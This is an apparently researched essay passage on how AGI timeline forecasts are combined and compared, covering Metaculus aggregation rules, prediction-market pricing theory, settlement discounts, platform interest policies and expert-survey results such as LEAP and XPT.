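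The simplest rule is to average the five probabilities for each date. The average is 46% for 2035 and 57% for 2040, so it passes 50% in late 2036.

We could average dates instead, which statisticians call averaging quantiles. The combined median is then the average of the five medians. But Hana has no median, so we have to pick a year to stand for "never". If we pick 2100, the average is 2050, and if we pick 2200, roughly where Metaculus' range ends, it is 2070.

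A third rule takes the middle probability for each date. Farah's probability is always the middle one, so the combined median date is the same as Farah's, the start of 2034.

Finally, we can weight people by wealth. Suppose they have $10,000 between them, of which Dana has $5,000, Emil $2,000 and the others $1,000 each. The weighted average of their probabilities then passes 50% in mid-2031. If Dana and Hana swap amounts, the average passes 50% in 2054.

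| Rule | Chance before 2030 | Combined median |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 29% | Late 2036 |
| Average the dates | 6% | 2050 or 2070 |
| Take the middle forecast | 30% | Start of 2034 |
| Weight by wealth, Dana richest | 44% | Mid-2031 |
| Weight by wealth, Hana richest | 21% | 2054 |

### Why the answers part

The first three rules would all give the same median if the five curves were symmetric and had the same shape, with evenly spaced medians. AGI forecasts rarely meet these conditions because they have long tails of late dates.

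The rules differ in how much influence they give an extreme forecaster. When we average probabilities, Hana's influence is limited because she can't go below 0%. If she became certain that AGI will never arrive, the combined median would move only about eight months later. Her influence has no limit if we average dates, while the same change would have no effect if we use the middle forecast.

The first and third rules give almost the same probability for 2030, 29% and 30%, even though their medians are nearly three years apart. This is another reason to compare probabilities for a fixed deadline instead of medians.

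Researchers who run surveys face the same choice. The 2016 survey of AI researchers averaged their probability curves. For the 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* departed from its original plan and fitted a gamma curve, defined by a shape and a scale, to each researcher's three answers. It then took the median shape and the median scale separately. The two medians can come from different people, so the combined curve may match nobody's forecast. A gamma curve also reaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent a forecast like Hana's.

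### The Metaculus rule

For date questions, Metaculus averages forecasters' probabilities, giving more weight to recent forecasts. The displayed median is the date by which the averaged probability reaches 50%, not the median of forecasters' individual medians. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus uses a weighted median of the forecasts. It publishes its code, so anyone can check the rule or run it on other data.

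Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each person, numbers these from oldest to newest, and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to e^√*n*. According to its FAQ, this means that on a question with *N* forecasters, about √*N* of them have to update to change the community prediction substantially.

The "general AI" question has about 1,900 forecasters, so √*N* is about 44. If all their forecasts are still active, the newest 60 or so carry half the weight and the newest 190 carry about 90%. Between June and October 2026, the median date moved more than two years earlier, and a few dozen people could have caused most of that shift.

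In a group of five, the newest forecast gets 32% of the weight and the oldest gets 9%. If Dana forecasts first and Hana last, with the others between them in the order of the table, the combined median is 2048. If the same five forecasts are made in the opposite order, it is late 2032.

Forecasters can also change the community prediction by withdrawing. In an example from the FAQ, three forecasters are at 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the community prediction drops to 50%.

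### What a market price averages

A trader in a prediction market decides how much to buy, based on their beliefs, their money and their attitude to risk, rather than reporting a probability. Manski (2005) objected in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* that economists were calling prices "market probabilities" without having shown how prices relate to traders' beliefs.

Manski worked out the market price when traders care only about expected profit and have fixed budgets. Such a trader spends the whole budget on Yes if their probability is above the price, and on No if it is below. If the price is 40%, a trader who thinks the probability is 41% therefore buys as much Yes as a trader with the same budget who thinks it is 99%.

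If our five forecasters each have $100 to bet on whether AGI arrives before 2030, the market price settles at 40%, although their average belief is 29%. At 40 cents, Dana and Emil spend their $200 on 500 Yes shares, and the other three spend their $300 on 500 No shares at 60 cents, so the two sides match. In general, the price settles where it equals the share of the money held by people whose beliefs are higher than the price.

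Manski also calculated that, at a price of π, the average belief can lie anywhere between π² and 2π − π². For Kalshi's 44% chance that OpenAI announces AGI before 2030, the range is 19% to 69%. It is much narrower near 0% or 100%, and at Polymarket's 12% it runs from about 1% to 23%. Traders who adjust their beliefs part of the way towards the price don't change the result, because they stay on the same side of it.

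Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) replied to an earlier draft by Manski. It argued that nobody had claimed the price was the average belief, only that prices predict events well, and that Manski hadn't offered a better way to combine what people know. This is a fair defence of markets as forecasting tools, but it doesn't help us compare Kalshi and Metaculus, because for that we need to know whether the same beliefs would have produced the same number on both.

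Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, answered the objection more directly. They assumed that traders are averse to risk and value money logarithmically, so that doubling their wealth is worth the same to a rich trader as to a poor one. Each trader then buys in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price. The resulting price equals the average belief weighted by wealth, which is the same as the simple average when wealth and beliefs are unrelated.

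They then tried other attitudes to risk. When beliefs were spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was typically within a point of the average belief. Doubling the spread increased the error, but the error stayed small for ordinary levels of risk aversion. Prices matched the average belief best between 20 and 80 cents and worst near zero or a dollar. They also looked at the 2004 US presidential election, when a contract on George W. Bush cost 55 cents and polls found that about 62% of people thought Bush was more likely to win. Several assumptions about traders all implied an average belief close to 55%.

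Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that the match may fail when beliefs are widely dispersed, especially if they fall into two camps. Beliefs about AGI may well be like that. Our five forecasters give probabilities from 2% to 60% for 2030. The price is 29% if they value money logarithmically, but 40% if they behave as Manski assumed. The difference of almost 11 points comes entirely from their attitude to risk.

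Traders who are less risk-averse than those with logarithmic utility tend to pull prices towards 50%. If Kalshi's traders are like this, their average belief about 2030 is probably below 44%, which would account for part of the spring gap between Kalshi and Metaculus. I don't know of any data on the beliefs of Kalshi's AGI traders that would show whether this is happening.

### Traders who follow the Kelly rule

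The logarithmic assumption has a practical counterpart in the Kelly rule, a formula that some gamblers and investors use to decide how much to stake. It makes wealth grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets. With a Yes share at price π, someone who believes the chance is *p* stakes this fraction of their wealth on Yes:

(*p* − π) / (1 − π)

A Kelly bettor whose belief *p* is below the price π stakes a fraction (π − *p*) / π of their wealth on No. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proved that the price among Kelly bettors is the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs.

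The proof is short. Dividing the stake by the price of a share gives the number of shares that a trader with wealth *w* buys, counting No shares as negative:

*w*(*p* − π) / (π(1 − π))

Every Yes share needs a matching No share, so these numbers must add up to zero across all traders. The bottom of the fraction is the same for everyone, which leaves Σ*w*(*p* − π) = 0, or

π = Σ*wp* / Σ*w*

With $100 each, our five forecasters would trade at 29.4 cents, the plain average of their beliefs. Dana would stake 43% of their wealth on Yes and Hana 93% on No. Few real people would risk so much, and many who use the rule stake only a set fraction of the full amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that the price is then still a weighted average, but each trader's weight is their wealth multiplied by that fraction, so a richer trader who uses a smaller fraction can have less weight than a poorer one.

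One justification for weighting traders by wealth is that accurate traders get richer. A Kelly trader's wealth is multiplied by *p*/π when a contract pays out and by (1 − *p*)/(1 − π) when it doesn't. Dana's would double if AGI arrived before 2030 and fall by 43% otherwise. Bayes' rule would multiply our confidence in each trader by the same factors. In a simulation with 100 traders who never changed their minds, the price still closely followed the observed frequency of the event over 150 rounds, because money moved to the traders whose beliefs fitted that frequency.

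Only a few AGI contracts have settled, far fewer than 150 rounds, so a trader's wealth mostly reflects their salary or their success in betting on other things. The theoretical guarantee is also weak for a single question. Over any series of contracts, the market's total log loss exceeds that of any given trader by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the trader's initial share of the wealth. If the best trader starts with 1%, this limit is 4.6, the log loss from giving a 1% chance to something that then happens.

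### When one trader sets the price

These results assume that no trader is large enough to move the price. On Manifold, one trader can often do so, because people trade with an automated market maker, a program that will always sell at a price set by a formula. Manifold uses a variant of a common type, described by Gebele and Matthes, in which the price depends on the ratio of Yes and No shares in a pool.

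In the basic version, the number of Yes shares in the pool multiplied by the number of No shares stays constant. The price of Yes is the number of No shares divided by the total number of shares in the pool. When someone buys Yes, the program turns their mana into equal numbers of Yes and No shares, adds both to the pool, and then gives the buyer enough Yes shares to restore the original product. This leaves the pool with fewer Yes shares and more No shares than before, which raises the price of Yes.

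How far a purchase moves a market's probability depends on the size of the pool. If a newcomer spends an entire starting balance of Ṁ1,000 on Yes in a market at 30%, the probability rises more in a small pool than in a large one.

| Shares of each kind in the pool when it stood at 50% | Price after the purchase |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 36% |

In the smallest pool, Ṁ35 is enough to move the price from 30% to 50%. Someone who still believes the probability is 30% could push the price back by spending about Ṁ53 on No, for an expected profit of Ṁ8. Few people would bother on a question that may stay open for years, so the published figure can be just the last trader's belief. Among our five forecasters, that would be 60% if Dana traded last and 2% if Hana did.

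Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, where prices come from traders' offers rather than a formula and a pool. To push up the price, a trader has to buy every share on offer below the new level, so the cost depends on how many shares other people are willing to sell. If someone has offered 10,000 shares at 31 cents, a small buyer can't push the price above 31 cents.

When hardly anyone has posted an offer, the displayed percentage can move without a trade. If the best offer to buy is at 20 cents and the best offer to sell is at 40, the displayed midpoint is 30%. A new offer to buy at 36 cents moves it to 38%. That offer costs nothing unless somebody accepts it, while a trader on Manifold has to spend mana to move the percentage.

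### Neglected forecasts

Forecasters on Metaculus can let their date distributions go stale, just as traders can with a price. Someone who said in 2024 that AGI had a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2025, and never updated the forecast, still has 30% of their probability on dates that have passed.

The lower quartile is a quick way to check whether a forecast still puts probability on dates that have passed. On Metaculus's latest list, the 25% date for "weakly general AI" is 23 September 2026. If the list is from October, a quarter of the forecast's probability was on dates that had already passed while the question was still open.

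Even if the list is from June, the forecast looks partly stale. It would have put a 25% probability on the next three months, or about 8 percentage points a month, but only about 2 points a month after that until the median in September 2027. Some forecasters may have expected Metaculus to resolve the question that summer, but more probably some hadn't updated their forecasts. The 25% date for "general AI" is in March 2028, so less than a quarter of that forecast's probability can be on dates that have already passed.

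Deleting 25% of the probability in the "weakly general AI" forecast and rescaling the rest to 100% would move the median from September 2027 to October 2028 and lower the chance before 2030 from 76% to 68%. If the "general AI" forecast had no such problem, the gap between the two questions for 2030 would shrink from 34 points to 26, so about a quarter of the apparent effect of definitions would be due to neglect.

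Our five forecasters show why thirteen months is probably too large a correction. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030 and none of them updates, the published median is still late 2036. If each person removes the years that have passed and rescales their own forecast, the median becomes 2040. Rescaling the combined curve instead gives 2050, because that reduces the influence of Dana and Emil, who had most of their probability on those years.

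The recency weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age, so they don't always limit the influence of old ones. If nobody updates for a year, the newest forecasts keep their full weight. Metaculus also withdraws a forecast automatically once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the user reaffirms it or has chosen a different setting. The "general AI" question runs from 2020 to 2199, so by default a forecast on it would stay for about 18 years.

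Scoring may have made the problem worse. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) argued that Metaculus' points rewarded people for copying the community forecast on every question, even ones they knew nothing about, and that people who do this rarely update. Metaculus has since replaced those points with other scores, but a copied forecast from that period stays in the average until it is updated or withdrawn.

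### Running several rules on the same forecasts

To measure this part of the mechanism effect, we can keep the forecasts fixed and change only the rule. MetaculR, a package for the programming language R, does this for yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. Its documentation shows six results for the same forecasts on one question:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Median, recent forecasts weighted more | 72% |
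| Average, recent forecasts weighted more | 72% |
| Median, equal weights | 78% |
| Average, equal weights | 77% |
| Average of log-odds | 73% |
| Average of log-odds, then made more extreme | 85% |

Using a median instead of an average hardly changes the result on this question, but giving recent forecasts more weight lowers it by 5 or 6 points. The last rule, which MetaculR takes from research on combining forecasts, pushes the average away from a baseline of 50%, on the theory that a crowd's average is usually too cautious. The results from all the rules span 13 points, or 6 if we leave that one out.

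Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022) applied a much wider set of rules to forecasts from geopolitical tournaments to find out why some rules are more accurate. For an AGI question we don't need to know which rule is best, so we don't have to wait for an outcome.

A partial version of the test doesn't require individual forecasts. Notes on Metaculus' data interface at skills.sh list an unweighted community prediction beside the default one, and the difference between them is the effect of the recency weights. The full test needs each forecaster's latest date distribution. From those distributions, we can calculate the chance of AGI before 2030 under the Metaculus rule, then treat the same forecasters as traders with equal budgets and find the price by Manski's method and by the Kelly rule.

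The comparison should use only rules that the platforms could plausibly be using. Averaging dates would add a lot to the spread for our five forecasters, but neither Metaculus nor an exchange does that. With equal weights, the average of their probabilities and the Kelly price are both 29%, and Manski's price is 40%. If these five people were on both Metaculus and an exchange, the aggregation rule alone could therefore account for up to 11 percentage points of the gap between the two platforms.

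## How money, time and payoffs move market prices

Manski's traders and the Kelly bettors buy as soon as the price differs from what they believe. Real traders also consider what else they could do with the money until the contract settles. That hardly matters for a football match on Saturday, but a contract on AGI before 2030 can tie up their money for years. A price that most traders think is wrong can therefore last, because correcting it earns too little.

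### The range of stable prices

Let *D* be the value today of a dollar paid at settlement. If a safe investment earns 4% a year, a dollar due in a year is worth about 96 cents now, so *D* is 0.96. A trader who gives the event a probability *p* values a Yes share at *pD*, and buys one only below that price. The same trader values a No share at (1 − *p*)*D*. A No share costs a dollar minus the price of Yes, so the trader buys No only if the Yes price is above

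1 − (1 − *p*)*D*

The trader does nothing at any price between these two limits, which are 1 − *D* apart whatever the trader believes. The settlement discount is the amount by which a contract trades below its expected payout because the money stays locked up. Here it keeps people from buying either side.

In April 2026, about 3.7 years before the deadline, Yes cost 44 cents on Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030. At a discount rate of 3.06% a year, the discount factor *D* is about 0.89. Someone who put the chance at 40% would have bought Yes only if it cost less than 36 cents, and No only if Yes cost more than 46 cents, so they had no reason to trade. The same was true of anyone who put the chance between about 37% and 49%.

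The effect is more striking for unlikely events. Suppose everyone who looks at a contract with the same deadline thinks the chance is 2%, but the price is 12 cents. A No share costs 88 cents and has a 98% chance of paying a dollar. The expected gain is 11%, but over 3.7 years that is only 2.9% a year, less than the 3.06% available elsewhere, so the price can stay at 12 cents. The settlement discount explains only why sceptics leave the price there. Some enthusiast must first have pushed it that high.

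Even a large disagreement may not be worth trading on. In June 2026, Metaculus gave "general AI" a 30% chance before 2030. A trader who thought 30% was also right for Kalshi's question would have expected 70 cents back from a No share costing 56 cents. Before interest, this is an expected return of about 6% a year, with a 30% chance of losing the whole stake, and many people would prefer to own an index fund.

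### When Yes pays early

These limits assume that Yes and No pay on the same day. If OpenAI announced AGI in 2027, Kalshi could presumably pay holders of Yes soon afterwards, though the rule shown by Solflare doesn't give a payment date. Holders of No always have to wait for the deadline. The chance of being paid early makes Yes shares more attractive and raises their price.

Kalshi's prices give a rough estimate of the effect's size. Of the 44 points for 2030, 15 come from announcements before 2027, 11 from 2027, and 18 from 2028 and 2029. If announcements are equally likely throughout each period, the average wait for a Yes payout is about 1.6 years. A dollar paid on a winning Yes share is then worth about 95 cents today, compared with about 89 cents for a dollar paid on a winning No share.

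With early payment, the trader who gives Yes a 40% chance would pay up to 38 cents for it instead of 36. A price of 44 cents now fits beliefs from about 37% to 46%. Only the top of that range has changed, and it is slightly lower than before.

### Estimating the discount from near-certain contracts

The calculation depends on the discount rate, which nobody can observe directly. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) estimates it from Polymarket contracts whose outcome was hardly in doubt. One was on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months a No share cost about 96 cents, and a buyer who waited for settlement earned about 4.2%. Few traders can have believed there was a 4% chance of his return, so 96 cents was probably about what they would pay for a nearly certain dollar that was months away.

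Gebele and Matthes studied markets that were listed by the end of 2025 and ran for at least two weeks. They kept those where one side stayed at 90 cents or more for seven daily readings in a row and didn't later collapse. For each length of time to settlement, they calculated the yearly return a buyer would earn at the highest prices, which should reflect the least doubt about the outcome. This return averaged 3.06% for the very highest prices, and 4.36% and 6.89% under two looser cut-offs that included slightly lower prices.

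They then tested whether these rates could explain a known error in market prices. Contracts priced at 90 cents or more were underpriced compared with how often they paid out, and the underpricing grew by about 1.7 cents for every extra 100 days to settlement. Dividing each price by the estimated *D* reduced this slope, the "horizon gradient", by 48% with the lowest rate and 88% with the highest. The adjustment worked slightly better when they estimated *D* from one set of events and applied it to another.

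Any doubt about the outcomes would also have lowered the prices, so the estimated rates are probably somewhat too high. The 88% figure may include some ordinary uncertainty as well as the settlement discount.

The correction also doesn't work for prices near the middle. Gebele and Matthes treat a price as the belief multiplied by *D*, which is reasonable for a nearly certain contract. But dividing Kalshi's 44-cent Yes price by 0.89 gives a 49% chance of an announcement, and dividing the 56-cent No price by 0.89 gives a 63% chance of no announcement, which add up to 112%. For a contract like this, the price and the discount rate narrow the belief only to a range.

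The table applies the lowest and highest rates to all three of Kalshi's prices from April 2026, leaving out early payment and interest.

| Deadline | Price of Yes | Beliefs that fit at 3.06% a year | Beliefs that fit at 6.89% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 15 cents | 13–15% | 11–16% |
| Before 2028 | 26 cents | 22–27% | 17–29% |
| Before 2030 | 44 cents | 37–49% | 28–56% |

The last row is the least certain, because nobody has measured what traders require for waiting almost four years. The estimates cover horizons only up to about a year. Within that year, the rate fell steeply over roughly the first 20 days, then rose again to a peak at around 230 to 260 days.

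Prices further from certainty show a related pattern. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared the prices of millions of trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, all between 5 and 95 cents, with what later happened. For each group of trades, it estimated a slope, the number by which the log-odds of the price must be multiplied to match how often the events occurred. A slope of 1 means that prices needed no correction, and a higher slope means that they were too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the slope averaged 1.32 for trades made more than a month before a contract closed and 0.99 for trades made in the last hour.

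With a slope of 1.32, a price of 12% would become a probability of about 7%, and 44% would become 42%. This is only an illustration, since it leaves out the second term in Le's correction and none of the six Kalshi categories covers AI. At horizons beyond a month, the slopes also differ greatly by subject, from 0.96 for entertainment to 1.74 for sports. Locked-up money affects both kinds of market, so it probably isn't the only cause.

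### A simulated market with and without interest

In real markets, the effect of waiting is hard to separate from the greater difficulty of predicting distant events. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating the traders. In each session, ten copies of the language model GPT-5.2 started with $10,000 each and traded contracts on an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%. Each copy received the results of 200 random draws at that probability, which gave it a good but imperfect estimate.

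After ten rounds of trading, the copies invested their remaining cash in a safe asset paying 4% a year or a risky one with an expected return of 10%. The contract settled after either four days or two years, and open positions earned either no interest or the same 4% as the safe asset. Maresca ran 100 sessions for each of the four combinations. Interest made little difference to the four-day markets, so the table leaves out the four-day markets with interest.

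| Final round | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in the market | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The longer wait increased the error by only 0.72 points, and interest removed about 83% of that increase. The effect on participation was much larger. Without interest, the traders kept most of their money out of the two-year market, but the few dollars they committed were enough to keep the price nearly right.

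Maresca had expected a bigger error because a model by Antweiler (2012), extended to fit the simulation, predicted about 6 points. In this model, long waits push prices towards 50% because the same discount gives a better return on the cheaper side. If the true probability is 20%, a Yes share at 18 cents has an expected return of 11%. A No share at 78 cents is also two cents too cheap, but its expected return is only about 2.5%. Buyers of Yes therefore need a smaller discount to make the wait worthwhile. Page and Clemen (2013) also found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points on Intrade, an older real-money exchange, for contracts with more than 100 days to run.

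The simulation suggests that the stable range shows how far prices could be off, not how far off they typically are. If a trader believes an event has a 5% chance and can earn 4% a year elsewhere, any price up to 12 cents is stable in a two-year market that pays no interest. The simulated prices mostly ended much closer to the truth than that. Similarly, traders' beliefs could average 37% when Kalshi's price is 44 cents, but the settlement discount alone is no reason to expect an average that low.

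However, the 0.72-point estimate may be too low for AGI markets. The simulated traders all had similar evidence about a probability that had a true value, so none resembled the enthusiast who buys at 12 cents when others believe 2%. Maresca also dropped the most cautious type of trader, who had rarely entered the market in trial runs, whereas people can ignore real AGI contracts altogether.

### What the platforms pay on held positions

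Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold have all tried to reduce the cost of waiting. Kalshi now pays 3.50% a year on cash and open positions, down from 4.05% when it introduced the payments in October 2024. In March 2026, Polymarket paid 4.00% on contracts about elections, the survival of political leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine, but not on contracts about AGI.

| Platform | What a held position earned | Main conditions | AGI contracts covered |
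|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi (December 2026) | 3.50% a year | Eligible US users with an average balance of at least $250 | Yes |
| Polymarket (March 2026) | 4.00% a year | Listed events only | No |
| Manifold (April 2026) | No interest, but free loans | Limits per market and per user | Yes, if the market meets the loan rules |

The interest Kalshi pays narrows the range of stable prices. Someone who could earn 4% elsewhere gives up only about half a percentage point a year by holding the 2030 contract. For that trader, a price of 44 cents fits beliefs of about 43–45%, whereas without the interest it would fit a range of 12 points or more. Someone who already keeps cash on Kalshi gives up no interest by betting with it.

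Other traders still have a wide range of beliefs at which they wouldn't trade. This includes people outside the United States, who don't receive the interest. It also includes an American who would otherwise invest in the stock market and expects to earn 10% a year there. That person wouldn't trade if they put the probability anywhere from roughly 30% to 55%. How much the settlement discount distorts Kalshi's price therefore depends on who is trading.

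Gebele and Matthes compared near-certain contracts on the two exchanges and found that Kalshi's prices stayed closer to a dollar and varied less with the time to settlement. Interest should have this effect, although the exchanges also differ in their users, fees and subjects.

Polymarket's OpenAI contract pays no interest, but settlement was only about seven months away when ClearMarket recorded a price of 12% in June 2026. Even if traders required a return of 6.89% a year, that price would fit only beliefs from about 8.5% to 12.5%. The other exchange's OpenAI contract has a longer wait but pays interest.

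Paying interest on only a few contracts could make prices on the others less accurate. A trader can hold both Yes and No in an eligible Polymarket event and collect 4% with very little risk. Gebele and Matthes point out that this trader may demand a better return from contracts that pay no interest, though they don't yet see the effect clearly in the data.

Manifold offered 5% interest in January 2026 and soon withdrew it. In an update to *New financial system* (2026), Manifold said that daily loans had made interest less necessary and that users were creating fake markets to collect it. According to the April copy of its FAQ, Manifold lends users 1–3% of their positions' value each day, interest-free, and takes the mana back when the market resolves. At 1% a day, a trader can borrow back the cost of an AGI bet in a little over three months and use that mana elsewhere for years.

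On short bets, the loans help less than interest. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* gives the example of a 100-mana bet on a coin flip by someone who values mana 1% less for each day it is delayed. With loans, the bet costs this person the equivalent of 6.6 mana in lost time, because each loan must be repaid at settlement. With interest of 1% a day, it costs 0.07 mana.

Loan limits matter more on long bets. A user's loans on one market can't exceed 5% of their equity, and a free user's total loans can't exceed 100%. A trader who has reached the total limit can't get mana back early by borrowing against a new bet on AGI. In January 2026, one heavy borrower in this position described having no mana left to bet on a three-year market with an expected return of over 5%. Play-money markets can therefore have their own version of the settlement discount, at least for the site's most active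 traders.

### If money is worth less after AGI

Waiting reduces the value of both Yes and No. A different distortion arises if a dollar is worth less in futures with AGI than in futures without it. An earlier example had traders who believed 40% but thought a dollar would be half as useful after AGI, and their price settled at 25 cents. In general, let *v* be the value of a dollar when Yes pays, compared with its value when No pays. If all traders share the belief *p*, and waiting costs nothing, the price π is

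π = *pv* / (*pv* + 1 − *p*)

The market's odds are the traders' odds multiplied by *v*. If *v* is below 1, the price understates the probability traders assign to AGI and so implies a later date than they expect. For Kalshi's contract, if *v* were one half, a price of 44% would reflect a belief of 61%. If *v* were zero, nobody would buy Yes at any price, however likely they thought AGI was.

People give two main reasons for a low *v*. AGI might make everyone so rich that a few extra dollars hardly matter, or it might kill everyone, so that nobody could collect. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky designed a bet around the second possibility. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start and is due to receive $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. An exchange reverses this order, so the buyer of Yes pays first and has to collect after the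 event.

Even Caplan's arrangement provides little information about probabilities. On Econlib (2017), he called it primarily a bet that inflation-adjusted interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which $100 would double over the term of the bet. Scott Sumner, another economist, asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan. The end of the world would also spare a borrower from repaying a mortgage, so someone who expects it would do best to borrow at the lowest rate available.

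Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that if people expected AGI soon, interest rates after inflation should be much higher, because people who expect to be rich or dead have less reason to save. They took the low rates as evidence that financial markets didn't expect AGI within ten years. In a prediction market, the same reasoning would make people who expect AGI soon especially reluctant to lock up money. Sceptics have no such reason to avoid buying No, so the price of Yes would fall further below the average belief.

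This applies less to the contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, because OpenAI can announce AGI without transforming anything. Someone holding a Yes share might receive the dollar within days and spend it in an economy that looks much the same. Suppose that in a quarter of the futures where OpenAI announces AGI, economic changes also halve the value of a dollar, and in the rest the dollar keeps its value. Then *v* is 0.875, and a price of 44% corresponds to a belief of about 47%. The distortion is 3 points, compared with 17 if the dollar always lost half its value.

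The direction of the effect is also uncertain. Another company might build AGI while OpenAI announces nothing, and No shares would then pay out in a transformed economy. Some traders may also value a dollar more after AGI. A programmer who expects to lose their job to it could buy Yes as insurance, even at a price above their own estimate of the probability. I think *v* is probably below 1 for a contract on superintelligence and close to 1 for a contract on a press release, but no data on traders' motives would settle the size of either effect.

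### Real money, play money and points

*Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber and colleagues, 2004), the classic test of whether real money improves accuracy, compared a real-money exchange, TradeSports, with a play-money one, NewsFutures, on 208 American football games. The two were about equally accurate, so the test found no clear benefit from money, even though money should give people a reason to look for information and correct bad prices.

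They suggested that real money may motivate people to find out more, while play money may give more weight to good forecasters, since people get rich on a play-money site by being right. On a real-money site, anyone with a high salary can move the price. But a football game settles within days, so the test couldn't show how a wait of several years affects either kind of market.

The argument for play money is also weaker on Manifold, because users can get mana without forecasting well. They can buy it, and an unbroken streak of daily bets earns up to 25 mana a day, or about 9,000 a year, nine times the starting balance. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* lists such sources of mana among the site's weaknesses, though it accepts that loans might improve long-range forecasts. Manifold defends itself by citing its calibration record and arguing that traders compete for prestige.

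Newer comparisons, such as Brier.fyi's matched questions, don't settle the matter. Le's data allow a different check, between large and small trades within Kalshi. If larger stakes made people more careful, prices in large trades should be closer to the truth. In political markets they were further from it, with a slope of 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for single-contract trades. Size made little difference in the other five categories, and the political result wasn't reliable on Polymarket. People who make large trades may also differ from other traders in other ways, so this doesn't show that money makes forecasts worse.

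Metaculus' points system has no settlement discount because forecasters don't have to stake anything. Someone who thinks an event has a 2% chance can enter 2% without giving up another investment. But forecasters also can't stake more when they are confident, and they gain little by correcting a neglected forecast.

Points don't avoid the problem of payoffs after AGI, however. On a yes-or-no question, Metaculus' log score rewards a forecast *q* in proportion to ln *q* if the event happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. A forecaster who cares only about points, and thinks they will be worth *v* times as much after AGI, does best by choosing *q* to maximise

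*pv* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

The best choice is *pv* / (*pv* + 1 − *p*), which is also the formula for the market price. With a belief of 40% and points worth half as much after AGI, this forecaster would enter 25%. The effect can therefore create a gap between Metaculus and an exchange only if people care about points and dollars differently. They probably do, since many Metaculus forecasters may just want to be right. Such a person would enter 40% on Metaculus but, if they expected dollars to lose half their value after AGI, would pay at most 25 cents for a contract on the same event on Kalshi.

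## Separating who forecasts from how forecasts are combined

Even a perfectly matched question mixes people with method, because each site has its own users as well as its own way of producing a number. When Metaculus beat Manifold on the 64 copied questions, it may have had better forecasters, a better way of combining their forecasts, or both. Suppose the two sites showed 40% and 25% on an identical question about AGI. Those would be only two of the four numbers needed to tell the causes apart:

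| | Combined by Metaculus' rule | Traded on Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus' forecasters | 40% | Unknown |
| Manifold's traders | Unknown | 25% |

Each column of the table holds the method fixed while the people vary, and each row does the reverse. Nobody has filled in the missing cells for these two sites, but researchers have made both kinds of comparison elsewhere. They compare people by putting one question to several groups in the same survey, and they compare methods by randomly assigning people to a market or a poll.

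### One AGI question, several groups

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also includes about 60 superforecasters, who had the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

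- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it did. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also put the probability at 80%, but expected it in 2047. The announcement's text doesn't include an AGI median for the public. For an easier milestone, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, the median was 2037 for the public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

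Since the AGI dates are conditional, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an unconditional median around 2057. Calculated the same way, the chance by 2047 is about 35% for the experts and 40% for the superforecasters. Both groups answered the same question in the same survey, so the difference of five percentage points is an estimate of the participant effect.

The gap between the panel and Metaculus is about ten times as large. The experts' chance for 2039 comes to 20%, while Metaculus' June forecast for "general AI" was about 70%. But the definitions differ, and the panel's question is about a vote. Someone who expects AGI in 2040, followed by ten years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2050 to the panel's question.

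Forecasts of votes are easy to misread. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes an earlier question in which forecasters estimated what percentage of the 2030 panel would say AI progress had been "rapid". The panel's report presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress, and its team later corrected the wording. A forecaster who was sure 30% of panelists would choose "rapid" should have answered 30%, even if they saw almost no chance of a majority choosing it. The AGI question avoids this problem because it concerns a majority, but some panelists may still have given the year they expect AGI itself.

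### The 2022 tournament

Four years earlier, superforecasters were the more sceptical group. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks. The questions included whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for a book on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI exists, and the date of "advanced AI". *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the median answers.

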